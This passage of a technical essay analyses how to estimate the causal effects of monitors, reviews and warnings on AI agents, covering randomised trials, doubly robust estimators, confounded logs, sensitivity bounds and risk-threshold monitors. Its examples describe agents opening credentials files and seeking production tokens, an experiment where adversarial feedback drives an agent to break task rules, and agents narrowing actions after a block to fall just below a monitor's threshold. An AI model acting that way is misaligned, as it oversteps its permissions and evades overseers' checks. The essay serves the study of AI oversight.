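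The harness also records how many reviews each run used, so a team can estimate how many a rule would require. Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, explain why the average number is not enough to choose a rule by. For example, one rule might trigger two reviews in every run, and another might trigger ten in a fifth of runs and none in the rest. Both average two, but a reviewer with time for five per run could not complete the ten. Kim and Jang's method picks the rule with the best outcome among those whose chance of exceeding the review budget stays below a set limit.

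### Why the augmented score tolerates a bad model

For the blip with randomised continuation, the analyst needs a prediction of how runs end but doesn't need the prediction to be right. Let $\hat m_a(h)$ be the predicted outcome after history $h$ and choice $a$, with later choices left to the coin, and let $e(h)$ be the probability of intervening, which was one half in all three experiments. Each decision point receives the score

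$$\hat D_t = \hat m_1(H_t) - \hat m_0(H_t) + \frac{A_t}{e(H_t)}\{Y - \hat m_1(H_t)\} - \frac{1-A_t}{1-e(H_t)}\{Y - \hat m_0(H_t)\}.$$

The estimate for a group is the average score of its decision points. In each score, the first two terms give the model's predicted effect, and the other two use the recorded outcome to correct it. Only one correction applies at any decision point, and it is multiplied by two when treatment is assigned by a fair coin.

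To see why errors in the model cancel, replace $\hat m_1$ with any prediction $r_1$, however poor, and write $m_1(h)$ for the true average outcome with the intervention. Among runs with history $h$, the overseer intervened in a share $e(h)$, and dividing by $e(h)$ restores these runs to full weight. Therefore

$$E\!\left[\frac{A_t}{e(H_t)}\{Y - r_1(H_t)\} \,\Big|\, H_t = h\right] = m_1(h) - r_1(h).$$

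The score also contains $r_1(h)$ itself. Adding it cancels the prediction and leaves $m_1(h)$. The same steps for the other choice leave $m_0(h)$, and the difference between the two is the blip.

We can check this with the constructed example, using runs in which the agent opened the credentials file without a first warning. When a fair coin decides whether to give the second warning, 46.7% of the warned runs and 56.7% of the unwarned runs end unsafely. Suppose a badly wrong model predicts 90% and 20%, so the warning appears to add 70 points of risk. The corrections average $46.7 - 90 = -43.3$ and $-(56.7 - 20) = -36.7$. The final estimate is $70 - 43.3 - 36.7 = -10$ points, which matches the true difference of $46.7 - 56.7$.

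The errors cancel only if each prediction comes from a model that was not fitted to the run in question, because a model fitted to that run could partly memorise how it ended. Sawarni and colleagues therefore divide the runs into five parts, keep all the decision points of a run together, and predict each part with a model fitted to the other four. The analysis must also use the intervention probabilities that the harness actually used. A doubly robust estimator needs only one of its two models to be right, and here the model of the overseer is right by design. Qian tested a closely related estimator in simulations with deliberately wrong outcome models, and its bias was close to zero with as few as 30 participants.

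All decision points in a run share the same ending, so the researchers add up each run's scores before calculating a standard error. Treating every tool call as an independent observation would make the confidence intervals too narrow.

The other two effects have less protection, because their estimates also depend on the blip model being right.

### What review achieved

In Retail, reviewing GPT-5 nano's calls raised its success rate, both for calls that look up information and for those that change something. The gains were clear for identifying the customer, retrieving order details, cancelling orders and changing the items in an order, but the intervals for catalogue lookups and payment changes included zero. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing lookups had almost no effect on average, but reviewing account-detail lookups helped. A team that saw only the average might have stopped reviewing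 all lookups, including the account-detail ones.

Sawarni and colleagues then tested their structural models on nine rules for GPT-5 nano. Each rule reviews every call of one kind, such as order-detail lookups, and no others. They used the models to estimate each rule's gain from the 2,280 randomised runs, and also ran each rule directly 456 times. Both methods gave a positive gain for all nine rules, and eight of the nine direct estimates were within the models' 95% intervals.

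This is the best evidence that the structural models work, since the direct runs don't depend on them, but it is a fairly loose test. If the never-review rule also had 456 runs and about half succeeded, each direct gain would have a margin of error of about 6.5 points, so a model could be wrong by several points without anyone noticing. The nine agreements on sign are also weaker evidence than they look, because every gain is measured against the same never-review baseline, and an unluckily low success rate there would raise all the direct gains together.

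Testing nine rules directly took 4,104 runs, not counting the baseline. The randomised experiment took only 2,280, and if the blip model is right, its data can provide an estimate for any rule that depends on recorded features.

In ToolSandbox, the most striking result for GPT-5 nano came from reviewing its calls to a tool that builds a timestamp from a date and a time, which raised the score by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). Across the whole group of time and calculation tools, the gain was 1.8 points (−0.2 to 3.8).

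The timestamp result may well be a fluke. There are 49 groups of decision points, and the intervals are not adjusted for that number. If review had no effect, we would still expect two or three of the 49 intervals to exclude zero. We calculate a p-value of about 0.018 for the timestamp result, while a standard correction for 49 comparisons would require about 0.001. An effect that stands out because it is large is also likely to be an overestimate. Sawarni and colleagues recommend treating such results as candidates for a new trial that names the tool in advance.

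Randomising at each decision point also gives imprecise estimates for rare calls. If an agent proposes a dangerous kind of command once in 2% of its runs, 2,280 runs give about 46 decision points, or 23 in each arm. If about half of those runs end badly, the estimated effect has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. An experimenter who can restore runs could branch from each of the 46 states many times, whereas randomisation alone needs new runs in which the agent proposes the command.

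### Adversarial feedback on impossible tasks

The third experiment tested an intervention meant to encourage bad behaviour, where interventions are usually meant to prevent it. ImpossibleBench consists of coding problems, some of which have tests that contradict each other, so no honest solution can pass. Sawarni and colleagues gave an agent, Qwen3.5 Flash, up to six actions on each problem. It could submit code, or stop and report that the tests were inconsistent. After each of the first five failed submissions, a coin flip determined whether the agent received a neutral note or adversarial feedback that encouraged it to break the task's rules. The outcome was a detected rule violation, so a positive effect is harmful. The researchers analysed 1,218 runs after excluding 18 with no recorded outcome.

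| State when the feedback arrived | Effect on rule violations (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| First submission has failed | +3.3 points (0.6 to 6.1) |
| Fifth submission has failed, one attempt left | +9.4 points (2.9 to 15.9) |
| Fewer than half of the tests pass | +0.3 points (−1.7 to 2.2) |
| At least 80% of the tests pass, but not all | +5.7 points (2.3 to 9.2) |

The agent seems to be more easily led astray when it has little time left or is close to finishing, though the evidence is better for being close to finishing. The difference between the last two rows has an interval of about 1 to 9 points, compared with about −1 to 13 for the difference between the first two. These intervals treat the estimates as independent, which is only roughly true because one run can contribute to several.

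These differences also don't show that running out of attempts makes an agent more suggestible. The coin randomised only the feedback, not the state of the run. A run reaches its fifth failure only if the agent has not yet succeeded, reported the tests or broken the rules, so the runs that get that far probably involve different problems from the rest. Up to four more notes may also follow the first one, and some runs with a neutral first note will receive adversarial feedback later, whereas no notes follow the fifth. The cause may not matter much to a team deciding where to guard against manipulation, because the feedback does the most damage in the late runs either way.

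This is the only one of the three experiments that measures a safety outcome directly, and it tests an attack rather than oversight. The review experiments measure task success or, in ToolSandbox, how closely the agent's work matched the requirements. The ToolSandbox score reflects some unwanted behaviour, because it falls to zero under certain failure conditions. For example, a customer-service agent could complete a refund correctly after looking through an account it had no reason to open. A reviewer who prevented this might leave the success rate unchanged, or lower it by using up steps. The gains from review are therefore weak evidence that review prevents unsafe actions.

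### Small agents and hand-made histories

Real histories are long and varied, so the blip models use a short list of hand-picked features. Retail has 24, of which sixteen record which tools the agent is proposing and most of the others record earlier events, such as an error or a correction by the reviewer. One feature is meant to show whether a customer has confirmed a change. It searches earlier messages for phrases such as "yes" or "go ahead", so "please don't go ahead" counts as a confirmation. The augmented score tolerates mistakes like this, but they can bias the other two effects.

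For ToolSandbox, Sawarni and colleagues chose the structure of the blip model after seeing how little data some coefficients had, and the published intervals don't include the uncertainty from that choice. They also fitted a structural model to the blip with randomised continuation, and it nearly always agreed with the augmented score. But when the probability of intervening is the same everywhere, both methods estimate almost the same average even if the blip model is wrong, so their agreement doesn't show that the model is right under a different continuation.

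The agents were also small. GPT-5 nano ran with minimal reasoning, while its reviewer was a newer model that used high reasoning effort and could replace its calls. Part of the gain may come from a better model taking over some of the steps. The researchers want to repeat the work with frontier agents on harder tasks, and they leave open whether the effects will shrink as agents improve.

### Leaving an action unreviewed

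HeartSteps withheld its suggestions while people were driving, because interrupting them could be dangerous. With agents, the danger usually comes from not intervening. If a company flipped a fair coin to decide whether to review each tool call on a live system, about half of the proposed database deletions would go ahead without review. This harms nobody in a simulated shop, but it would expose real customers to a risk they hadn't agreed to.

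The objection to randomising is weaker when nobody knows whether the intervention helps. Vasudev and colleagues' critic was accurate but made several agents perform worse, so a company that had deployed it everywhere would have done more harm than one that had randomised it. A company that currently reviews nothing removes no protection by reviewing half of its agents' calls at random. The objection is strongest where there is good reason to think review prevents serious harm, which is also where a reliable estimate would be most valuable.

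One solution is to review the most dangerous actions every time and randomise only the rest. Qian's definition of the effect allows for decision points that are not eligible for randomisation. The effects of other interventions then apply to a system that always reviews the most dangerous actions. However, the data contain no examples of these actions going unreviewed, so a structural model can only extrapolate from safer actions to predict what would happen without review.

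Another option is to randomise with unequal probabilities. Klasnja and colleagues planned to send suggestions only 40% of the time, to avoid annoying people. An experimenter worried about safety could review a random 90% of calls instead of half. For the same precision, the number of decision points has to grow in proportion to $1/\{e(1-e)\}$, where $e$ is the probability of review. Reviewing 90% of calls would therefore take about 2.8 times as many decision points as reviewing half, and reviewing 99% would take about 25 times as many.

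A company could also compare two kinds of review, such as a cheap model and an expensive one, so that no action goes unchecked. This would show whether the expensive reviewer is worth the money, but not what either achieves compared with no review.

Sometimes the harness can randomise an intervention at an early step and still block the harm at the end. In the login example, it could randomise the warning before the token search, refuse any command that uses the production token, and count the attempt as the unsafe outcome. The experimenter would learn whether the warning prevents attempts, without any harm to the production server. But this works only for harms that the harness can recognise with certainty, which are the ones where a company least needs a monitor's judgement.

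None of these precautions helps with harms that almost never occur. Klasnja and colleagues advise against micro-randomised trials for very rare events, such as manic episodes in bipolar disorder, because few participants would have one during the study. An agent that destroys a production database once in 100,000 runs poses the same problem. To study such cases, experimenters will probably have to build simulated tasks that provoke the behaviour much more often than ordinary work does.

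## Whether the record contains what determined the intervention

Experimenters can't safely leave dangerous actions unreviewed, and they seldom observe rare harms, so they may still want to use ordinary logs. The main objection is that a log may omit whatever made the overseer step in. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, write that sequential exchangeability is "almost always violated" when nobody knows the rule behind the recorded decisions. If the overseer is an automated monitor, though, somebody may know the rule. Overlap is a separate requirement from sequential exchangeability, and a log can meet either without the other.

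### What the overseer could see

In the constructed example, half of the agents have misread the task, and the log doesn't show which. This causes no confounding, because the monitor can't see it either. In 3,000 runs, the agent opened the credentials file without a first warning, and two thirds of these agents have misread the task. The monitor warns 80% of them whether or not they have misread it, so misreading is equally common in the 2,400 warned runs and the 600 unwarned ones. The unsafe share is 46.7% in the warned runs and 56.7% in the unwarned ones, and this difference comes from the warning alone.

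Kreif, Sofrygin and colleagues make the same argument about diabetes care in *Exploiting non-systematic covariate monitoring to broaden the scope of evidence* (2020). A doctor can't respond to a blood sugar level that nobody has measured, except through symptoms the patient reports, which the record then has to include.

Suppose a colleague of the developer replaces the monitor. He knows the project and can often tell when an agent has misread the task, so he warns 90% of the agents that have misread it and 60% of the rest. He still warns in 2,400 of the 3,000 runs, but 50.0% of the warned runs now end unsafely, compared with 43.3% of the unwarned ones. The warning seems to raise the risk by 6.7 percentage points, although it still lowers every agent's risk by 10 points. The g-formula, weighting and g-estimation would all repeat this error, even with a larger log.

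An automated monitor is safer in this respect only if the company stores the monitor's version, settings and exact input, including any truncation. Namkoong and colleagues point out that even automated systems at technology companies depend on features that nobody logs. For example, a monitor might look up the user's past violations in a separate database. The version matters because a company might release a stricter monitor in the same week as a better agent. The stricter monitor's extra warnings would then go mostly to the better agent, so they would look more effective than they are.

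Whether the record is sufficient can also depend on who analyzes it. If a monitor reads the agent's full private reasoning but the stored log contains only a summary, as Codex's does, the monitor may react to a misreading that an outside analyst can't see. This would confound the outside analyst's estimates but not the company's.

### Summaries that lose the cue

An analyst who has the complete record can still lose exchangeability by condensing it. Suppose a program labels each run in the constructed data by whether the agent opened the credentials file, and mislabels one run in ten at random. If we adjust for this label instead of whether the agent actually opened the file, the second warning's estimated effect changes from −10 points to +0.1.

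The errors do this much damage because they are concentrated in the smaller comparison groups. Among the runs labelled as opening the file, 1,300 had no second warning, and in 400 of those the agent never opened the file. These 400 much safer runs make up almost a third of the comparison group. The label hides the entire effect here, even though its 90% accuracy would be respectable in most text classification work.

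If the log contains the monitor's own probability of warning, such as 0.8 or 0.2, the analyst can use it for weighting and doesn't have to work out from the text what the monitor noticed.

### Monitors that leave nothing to chance

If a monitor follows a fixed rule and the log contains everything it read, the monitor makes the same choice in every run with the same history. Exchangeability then holds, but there are no runs with the same history and different choices to compare.

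Suppose the constructed monitor always gives the second warning once the agent has opened the file. To estimate the unsafe share under "never warn", the g-formula needs the share for unwarned runs in which the agent opened the file, and no such runs exist. If we call this unknown share $x$, then

$$E[Y(\text{never warn})] = 0.6x + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.6x + 0.08.$$

Since $x$ could be anything from 0 to 1, the never-warn rate could be from 8% to 68%. The always-warn rate is still 28%, so the effect of warning is between −40 and +20 percentage points. More runs from the same monitor would not narrow this range.

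We can narrow the range of possible effects by assuming that a second warning never raises the risk. Then $x$ must be at least the 46.7% we observe with the warning, so the never-warn rate is at least 36% and the effect lies between −40 and −8 points. But Vasudev and colleagues' accurate critic made several agents worse, so this assumption may presuppose what we are trying to measure.

### Long runs

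Randomisation guarantees overlap in principle, but when runs are long, many intervention sequences may never appear in the data. If a fair coin decides whether to intervene at each of 20 decision points, the probability that a run receives no intervention is $1/2^{20}$, or about one in a million. Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, calculates that even with ten decision points, a trial needs nearly 12,000 subjects to have less than a 1% chance of missing some sequence of treatments. By the same calculation, 20 decision points would need about 19 million.

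Experimenters, like analysts of logs, can have too few runs that follow the rule they want to evaluate. If a monitor intervenes at each step with probability 10%, about 12% of 20-step runs will have no intervention, which is plenty for evaluating a rule of never intervening. Almost no runs will have an intervention at every step, as they would under a rule of always intervening.

Uneven probabilities make matters worse. For $N$ logged runs and a fixed rule $\pi$, the effective sample size is roughly

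$$\frac{N}{E_\pi\!\left[\prod_{t} 1/P(A_t = \pi(H_t) \mid H_t)\right]},$$

where the average is over the histories that $\pi$ would produce. For "always warn" in the constructed data, the first decision contributes a factor of $1/0.5 = 2$ and the second a factor of $0.4/0.8 + 0.6/0.2 = 3.5$. Dividing 10,000 by 7 gives about 1,430. If a run had five independent decision points like the second one, 10,000 runs would be worth only 19. With ten such points they would be worth less than one.

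Kreif and colleagues had this problem with 51,179 patients. Standard weighting performed poorly when they required patients to have followed both a treatment rule and a fixed schedule of blood tests, because so few had done both.

Capping the weights reduces the variance, but in the constructed example a cap of 5 shrank the estimate from −14 points to −1.4. A cap of 2.5 makes all the weights equal, which gives the same +10 as the naive comparison. Capping therefore moves the estimate back toward the comparison that weighting was supposed to replace. If the estimate changes a lot between reasonable caps, the log doesn't contain enough information about the rule.

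### Recording the probability of intervening

The easiest remedy is to log the probability with which the monitor made each choice. In *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) show how much this can achieve for systems that choose content for users, such as a language model that writes two loan pitches for each reader and sends one of them at random. The model tailors both pitches to the reader, so people who receive concrete pitches differ from people who receive vague ones.

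They propose logging the pitch that wasn't sent, together with its relative probability. With equal probabilities, the effect is then

$$E[Y \mid \text{concrete sent, vague not sent}] - E[Y \mid \text{vague sent, concrete not sent}].$$

The model had prepared one pitch of each kind for every reader in both groups, so only chance determined which group a reader was in. Athey and colleagues prove that this comparison identifies a causal effect even if unrecorded traits of the reader influenced both the pitches and the outcome. The proof assumes that the choice within each pair was random with known probabilities. The comparison measures the effect of concrete pitches as this model writes them, including the effect of whatever else tends to accompany concreteness.

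For a monitor that either warns or doesn't, the alternative is obvious, and only the probability of warning has to be logged. If the monitor also writes its own warnings, a company could have it draft a stern and a mild one, send one at random and keep both in the log. The company could then compare how well the two kinds work without modelling the agent's state.

Some language models report the probability of each token they produce. The probability of a whole response can become extremely small when the response is long, and *OTROPE* (2026) proposes a way to evaluate models without using it. The probability of a monitor's yes-or-no answer is much easier to handle because the answer is short, but *Causal Judge Evaluation* warns that the reliability of reported probabilities depends on how the provider implements them.

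If nobody logged the probability, the company can rerun the monitor on the stored context. Athey and colleagues recommend repeating this until the original decision has come up $r$ times. If that takes $T$ repetitions, $T/r$ is an unbiased estimate of the weight $1/P$. For a warning that had a 20% chance, with $r = 5$, it takes 25 repetitions on average. Using a fixed number of repetitions works less well, because one over an estimated probability is too large on average, by roughly 20% in this example with 20 repetitions.

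Athey and colleagues consider one exposure per user and find that values of $r$ from five to ten add only a few percent to the variance. The weight for an agent run is a product of many such estimates. This product stays unbiased if the repetitions are independent, but the noise compounds. We calculate that with ten decisions, each with probability one half, $r = 5$ would multiply the average squared weight by 2.6, while $r = 50$ would raise it by only 10%.

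Rerunning works only if the monitor is the same as before. To check this, Athey and colleagues compare the original decisions with the reruns. Among decisions that the reruns make 30% of the time, the monitor should originally have made about 30%. This check would catch a changed model or prompt, but not the well-informed colleague, who warned in 80% of the runs, as the monitor did. A company that shows old transcripts to a panel of reviewers could get well-calibrated probabilities and still have a confounded log.

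The method also needs some randomness in the monitor's decisions. Athey and colleagues recommend dropping cases where the monitor always or almost always makes the same decision. The estimate then applies only to runs where the decision could vary, and those may not be the dangerous ones.

### When people choose the intervention

In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) reach a less encouraging conclusion about logs of human choices. In their setting, users choose a language model, and unrecorded preferences affect both that choice and the score they give. Jin and Syrgkanis combine a large log of this kind with both a small experiment that randomises the choice of model and a simulator that can rerun any model on a stored prompt.

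They prove that the experiment and the simulator are enough to recover how well each model would perform. If $x$ is the prompt, $a$ the model and $m$ its output, the model's value is

$$q(x,a) = E_{m \sim \text{simulator}(x,a)}\bigl[\,E[Y \mid x, m, \text{experiment}]\,\bigr].$$

The simulator produces the outputs, and the experiment measures how people score them. The formula doesn't use the log, which can make the estimate more precise but can't make the comparison valid.

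The theorem requires the simulator to reproduce what each model would have written, and the experiment to include outputs of the same kinds. Scores must mean the same thing in all the data, and the prompts in the experiment must represent the target population. The user's unrecorded state must also have no effect on the output, given the prompt and the model. Jin and Syrgkanis say this last assumption fails in multi-round use, where the user reacts to one output and so shapes the next. Their theorem therefore doesn't cover runs in which a developer answers an agent's questions halfway through.

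They tested several estimators on stored summaries of news articles, using a log and an experiment they constructed by resampling. The table shows the average loss from recommending the wrong model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Logged outcomes | Randomised outcomes | Loss using the experiment alone | Loss using the best method with the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 |
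| 20,000 | 20 | 0.0140 | 0.0120 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.0118 | 0.0120 |

The log seems to help when there are only 20 randomised outcomes and to add nothing when there are 200. Even the benefit with 20 is uncertain. The experiment-only method never uses the log, so its loss with 20 outcomes should be the same in both rows, but it differs by 0.003, which is about as large as the log's apparent advantage.

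The two papers are compatible because their logs differ. Athey and colleagues' logs record an algorithm's random choices, so each choice is a small experiment. In Jin and Syrgkanis's log, users made the choices, and nobody knows the probabilities behind them. By this reasoning, logs of automated monitors can support causal claims by themselves, but causal claims from logs of human overseers also require an experiment.

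### Chance near the threshold

Many monitors compute a risk score and intervene above a threshold. A company that won't randomise dangerous cases may accept some randomness among borderline ones. In a tie-breaker design, which Owen and Varian (2018) analyse in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*, the probability of intervening at score $s$, with threshold $c$, is

$$P(A = 1 \mid s) = \begin{cases} 0, & s < c - \Delta \\ \tfrac12, & |s - c| \le \Delta \\ 1, & s > c + \Delta. \end{cases}$$

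Suppose a tenth of all decision points fall inside the window, split evenly around the threshold. Then 2.5% of decision points lose an intervention they would have had, and another 2.5% gain one. The highest-risk actions always get an intervention. The company learns the effect for borderline cases without assuming anything about unrecorded causes, but it would still have to extrapolate to estimate effects outside the window. *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs* (2021) mentions earlier simulations with much wider windows, which randomised 20% to 50% of subjects.

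With $\Delta = 0$ this becomes a regression discontinuity design, which needs no deliberate randomness. The analyst compares runs that scored just above the threshold with those just below, assuming that nothing else about the runs changes abruptly at the threshold. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) used this design to evaluate Facebook's automated moderation and found that deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking by its author and in the same thread, although the effect in threads with more than 20 comments was not statistically significant. Hiding comments had small and insignificant effects.

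Agents complicate the comparison because they react to the monitor. Cursor's agents often narrow an action after a block, so later proposals may collect just below the threshold for reasons that also affect the outcome. Using only the first proposal in each run that comes near the threshold avoids this. The comparison then estimates a blip in which the monitor behaves as usual afterwards, and many of the runs just below the threshold will receive a warning a step or two later.

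A language model may also give the same transcript different scores. *Noise-Induced Randomization in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2020) treats this kind of measurement noise as the source of randomness. If repeated scores for a command range from 0.55 to 0.65 and the threshold is 0.6, whether the agent got a warning was a matter of chance. Narita and Yata's *Algorithm as Experiment* (2021) combines known probabilities and thresholds in one framework for data that algorithms generate.

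### Rules close to existing practice

Analysts can also ask a question that the log is able to answer. "Never warn" is a drastic change, and few companies plan to make it. Kennedy's incremental interventions instead multiply the odds of intervening by a chosen factor $\delta$. If the overseer intervened with probability $e(h)$, the new probability is

$$\frac{\delta\, e(h)}{\delta\, e(h) + 1 - e(h)}.$$

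With $\delta = 1.5$, a 50% chance becomes 60% and a 5% chance becomes 7.3%. Probabilities of 0 and 1 don't change, so the method doesn't need overlap.

For the monitor that always gives the second warning once the agent has opened the file, we can only determine from the logs that the unsafe share would be between 8% and 68% if it never warned. But we can calculate from the same logs that doubling the odds of a warning, wherever the monitor might or might not have warned, would lower the unsafe share from 34.0% to 32.9%. A team deciding whether to make a working monitor slightly more sensitive may need only this second result.

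The advantage grows with the length of the run. For 10,000 runs with a fair coin at every decision point, we calculate these effective sample sizes:

| Decision points | "Never intervene" | Odds of intervening multiplied by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 312 | 8,219 |
| 10 | 10 | 6,756 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 4,564 |

*Incremental Intervention Effects in Studies with Dropout and Many Timepoints* (2019) proves that the efficiency gain from using incremental effects can be nearly exponential in the number of decision points. Bonvini, McClean and Branson (2021), in *Incremental causal effects*, also recommend these effects especially for repeated treatments, where overlap is more likely to fail.

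Kennedy acknowledges that such effects are more descriptive than prescriptive. Nobody can directly set a human reviewer's odds of warning, and lowering a monitor's threshold doesn't multiply all its odds of warning by the same number.

Modified treatment policies start from what the overseer would have done and adjust it. *Nonparametric Causal Effects Based on Longitudinal Modified Treatment Policies* (Díaz, Williams and colleagues, 2021) extends them to repeated treatments. In its medical example, the policy raises a measure of blood oxygen by 50 units in patients with respiratory failure. A company might similarly ask what would happen if the harness allowed five fewer tool calls before each review, applying the reduction only where the log contains comparable runs with that lower limit. Some of these policies need stronger exchangeability because they depend on the overseer's intended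 choice as well as the recorded history.

None of these rules corrects for an unrecorded cause. They solve the overlap problem only.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

If nobody can rule out an unrecorded cause, a sensitivity analysis shows how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. A common version, due to the statistician Paul Rosenbaum, limits how far the hidden cause can shift the odds of intervening. For any two values $u$ and $u'$ of the hidden cause,

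$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; \frac{P(A=1 \mid h,u)\,/\,P(A=0 \mid h,u)}{P(A=1 \mid h,u')\,/\,P(A=0 \mid h,u')} \;\le\; \Gamma.$$

$\Gamma = 1$ means no hidden confounding. For a yes-or-no outcome, the limit implies that the odds that warned runs would have ended unsafely without the warning differ from the odds observed in unwarned runs by at most a factor of $\Gamma$.

Among the 3,000 runs in which the agent opened the file without a first warning, 56.7% of the unwarned runs end unsafely. With $\Gamma = 1.5$, between 47% and 66% of the warned runs could have ended unsafely without the warning. If the same limit applies to the unwarned runs, the effect of the warning lies between about −20 percentage points and zero. The conclusion that the warning helps therefore holds for any hidden cause with $\Gamma$ below about 1.5.

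Whether that is reassuring depends on who gave the warnings. $\Gamma$ can be large even when the warning rates don't sound extreme. The colleague who warned 90% of the agents that had misread the task and 60% of the others had odds of warning of 9 and 1.5, so $\Gamma$ was 6.

Small biases compound over repeated decisions. Namkoong and colleagues illustrate this with a treatment that has no effect. In an oversight version of their example, suppose half of all runs will end unsafely whatever the overseer does, and the overseer can weakly predict which ones. At every decision point, the overseer warns 55% of the time in those runs and 45% of the time in the rest, which corresponds to $\Gamma = 1.5$. After ten decision points, about 88% of the runs with a warning every time end unsafely, compared with 12% of the runs with no warnings. The warnings appear very harmful even though they have no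 effect, and no standard method can correct this bias from the log.

Bounds on a policy's effect are more informative if the hidden cause affects only one decision. Namkoong and colleagues simulated sepsis patients whose doctors chose initial antibiotics partly on the basis of unrecorded illnesses and then followed standard protocols. They generated data with $\Gamma = 5$, and their bounds distinguished the policies with and without antibiotics up to $\Gamma = 5.6$, while a cruder bound could no longer do so at 1.75. Even with only one confounded decision, they found that overlap became a problem beyond about ten steps. An agent run could have the same structure if a developer uses private knowledge to set the permissions at the start and an automated monitor then takes over.

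Methods for hidden causes that act throughout a run are less mature. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (Bruns-Smith, 2022) derives worst-case bounds for hidden causes that are drawn afresh in each period, but an agent's misreading of its task usually persists. *Sensitivity models and bounds under sequential unmeasured confounding in longitudinal studies* (Tan, 2023) derives the tightest possible bounds for repeated treatments, given unlimited data. *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (Shen, Bacak and Kennedy, 2026) derives similar bounds for rules that shift the odds of treatment, and reports that practical estimators for the repeated case don't yet exist.

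### Checking a log against an experiment

The direct way to measure how large these errors are in practice is to estimate the same effect twice on the same agents, once from ordinary logs and once from a randomised experiment. Arguments about assumptions can't settle this. Jin and Syrgkanis call for deployment logs paired with randomised trials of this kind. Sawarni and colleagues ran nine rules directly, but that doesn't provide this test because the estimates they checked already came from randomised interventions.

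A company could run its usual monitor on most tasks and randomly assign the rest to one of two intervention rules. Before seeing the trial's results, analysts would commit to an estimate from the logs for the same rules, outcome and mix of tasks. With 10,000 runs in each part and numbers like those in the constructed example, the difference between the two estimates would have a standard error of about 1.8 points. The test would have an 80% chance of detecting a disagreement of about 5 points, enough to catch the errors of 10 points or more that simple comparisons produce.

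An easier first step is for an analyst to take runs from an existing randomised experiment and discard some so that the rest look as though a reactive monitor had chosen the interventions. This would show whether the estimators and text summaries work on real transcripts. It can't show what real overseers know that the log omits, because the analyst invented the rule for discarding runs.

The full test would be most informative if a company ran it on both an automated monitor and human reviewers. If the reasoning about exchangeability is right, the estimate from the log should match the trial result for the monitor and may well differ from it for the reviewers. If the two also differ for the monitor, the analysts could repeat the estimate using the monitor's recorded probabilities instead of probabilities predicted from the text. If that fixes the disagreement, the summary of the text was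 at fault. Otherwise, they would have to look for an input that nobody stored.

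## Whether predicting failure tells an overseer when to act

A team that has estimated the effects of its warnings and restrictions still has to decide when to use them during each live run. Most monitors predict how likely the run is to fail and intervene when that risk is high, without estimating the effect of intervening.

### Scoring risk and setting a threshold

Developers usually build a failure-predicting monitor in three steps. First, they train a model on finished runs to predict failure from a partial history. Then they calibrate its score so that, for example, about 70% of histories that score 0.7 end in failure. Finally, they choose a threshold, and the monitor intervenes whenever the score is above it. *NEXUS* (2026), a safety layer for agents that use tools, scores each plan on nine features, including its length and whether it contains irreversible steps. Calibrating the score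 with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from raw scores to probabilities, cut the calibration error by a factor of about 6.5. The calibrated score then helps decide which plans to escalate.

Predicting failure can save money when the intervention is to stop the run. In *StopLoss* (2026), Liang, Ma and colleagues trained small models to predict failure from an agent's last three actions and their results. They set the threshold for stopping so that the monitor would stop at most 5% of a sample of successful runs. On 425 software repairs, it stopped six of 119 failing runs and three of 306 successful ones, and the cost per solved task fell by 4.5%. On a more expensive benchmark with the same agent, the cost fell by 24%, but the monitor stopped more than a quarter of the successful runs. In *BAGEN* (2026), the model itself estimated whether it could still finish within its budget.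 Stopping when the estimate was "impossible" saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports token savings of up to 60.2% from another early-stopping system.

Even for deciding when to stop a run, the model that predicts failure most accurately isn't always the best monitor. In the StopLoss experiments, Claude Opus 5 predicted failure more accurately than any other model, but using it as the monitor raised the cost per solved task by 35% because its checks cost more than they saved.

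Calibration is also harder for whole runs than for single steps. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being correct, and one error ruins the run, about 60% of runs succeed when errors are independent. If the errors all fall in the same 5% of runs, 95% succeed. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that calibrated step scores don't guarantee a calibrated forecast for the run. In their experiments, agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict better than the step number alone.

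### Equal risk, different effects

Suppose two runs of the login task each have an 80% chance of ending unsafely. In the first, a warning would lower the risk to 30%. In the second, it would change nothing, for example because the production token is already in a script that runs on a timer. A monitor that has only the risk score must warn in both runs or neither.

If an interruption does as much harm as a 10-point increase in risk, and the two kinds of run are equally common, warning in both gives an average net benefit of 15 points. Warning only in the first kind gives 20 points. A threshold can also exclude runs that would benefit. For example, a warning that lowers the risk from 40% to 5% is worth giving, but a monitor with a threshold of 50% would not give it.

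Zhang and colleagues turn this objection into a definition. Let $U_a$ be the utility of a run if the controller takes action $a$ after history $h$, with all costs included, and let $Q_a(h)$ be its average. The failure probability depends only on what happens if the agent continues:

$$p_{\text{fail}}(h) = P(U_{\text{cont}} \le 0 \mid h).$$

The intervention advantage is the gain from intervention $i$ compared with continuing:

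$$\tau_i(h) = Q_i(h) - Q_{\text{cont}}(h).$$

It is a blip measured in utility, so here a positive value is good.

A summary $g(h)$, such as a risk score, is sufficient for the decision if some rule that uses only $g(h)$ always picks a best action. With two actions, this means that $g$ must reveal whether $\tau$ is positive or negative. If a summary isn't sufficient, even the best rule that uses it loses

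$$\text{Gap}(g) = E\Bigl[\max_a Q_a(h)\Bigr] - E\Bigl[\max_a E[Q_a(h) \mid g(h)]\Bigr].$$

In the example with two equally risky runs, the loss is $20 - 15 = 5$ points. More data would not reduce it, because the score was already exactly right in both runs.

Recalibrating the score doesn't help either. For any strictly increasing function $T$ and threshold $t$,

$$\{h : T(g(h)) > T(t)\} = \{h : g(h) > t\}.$$

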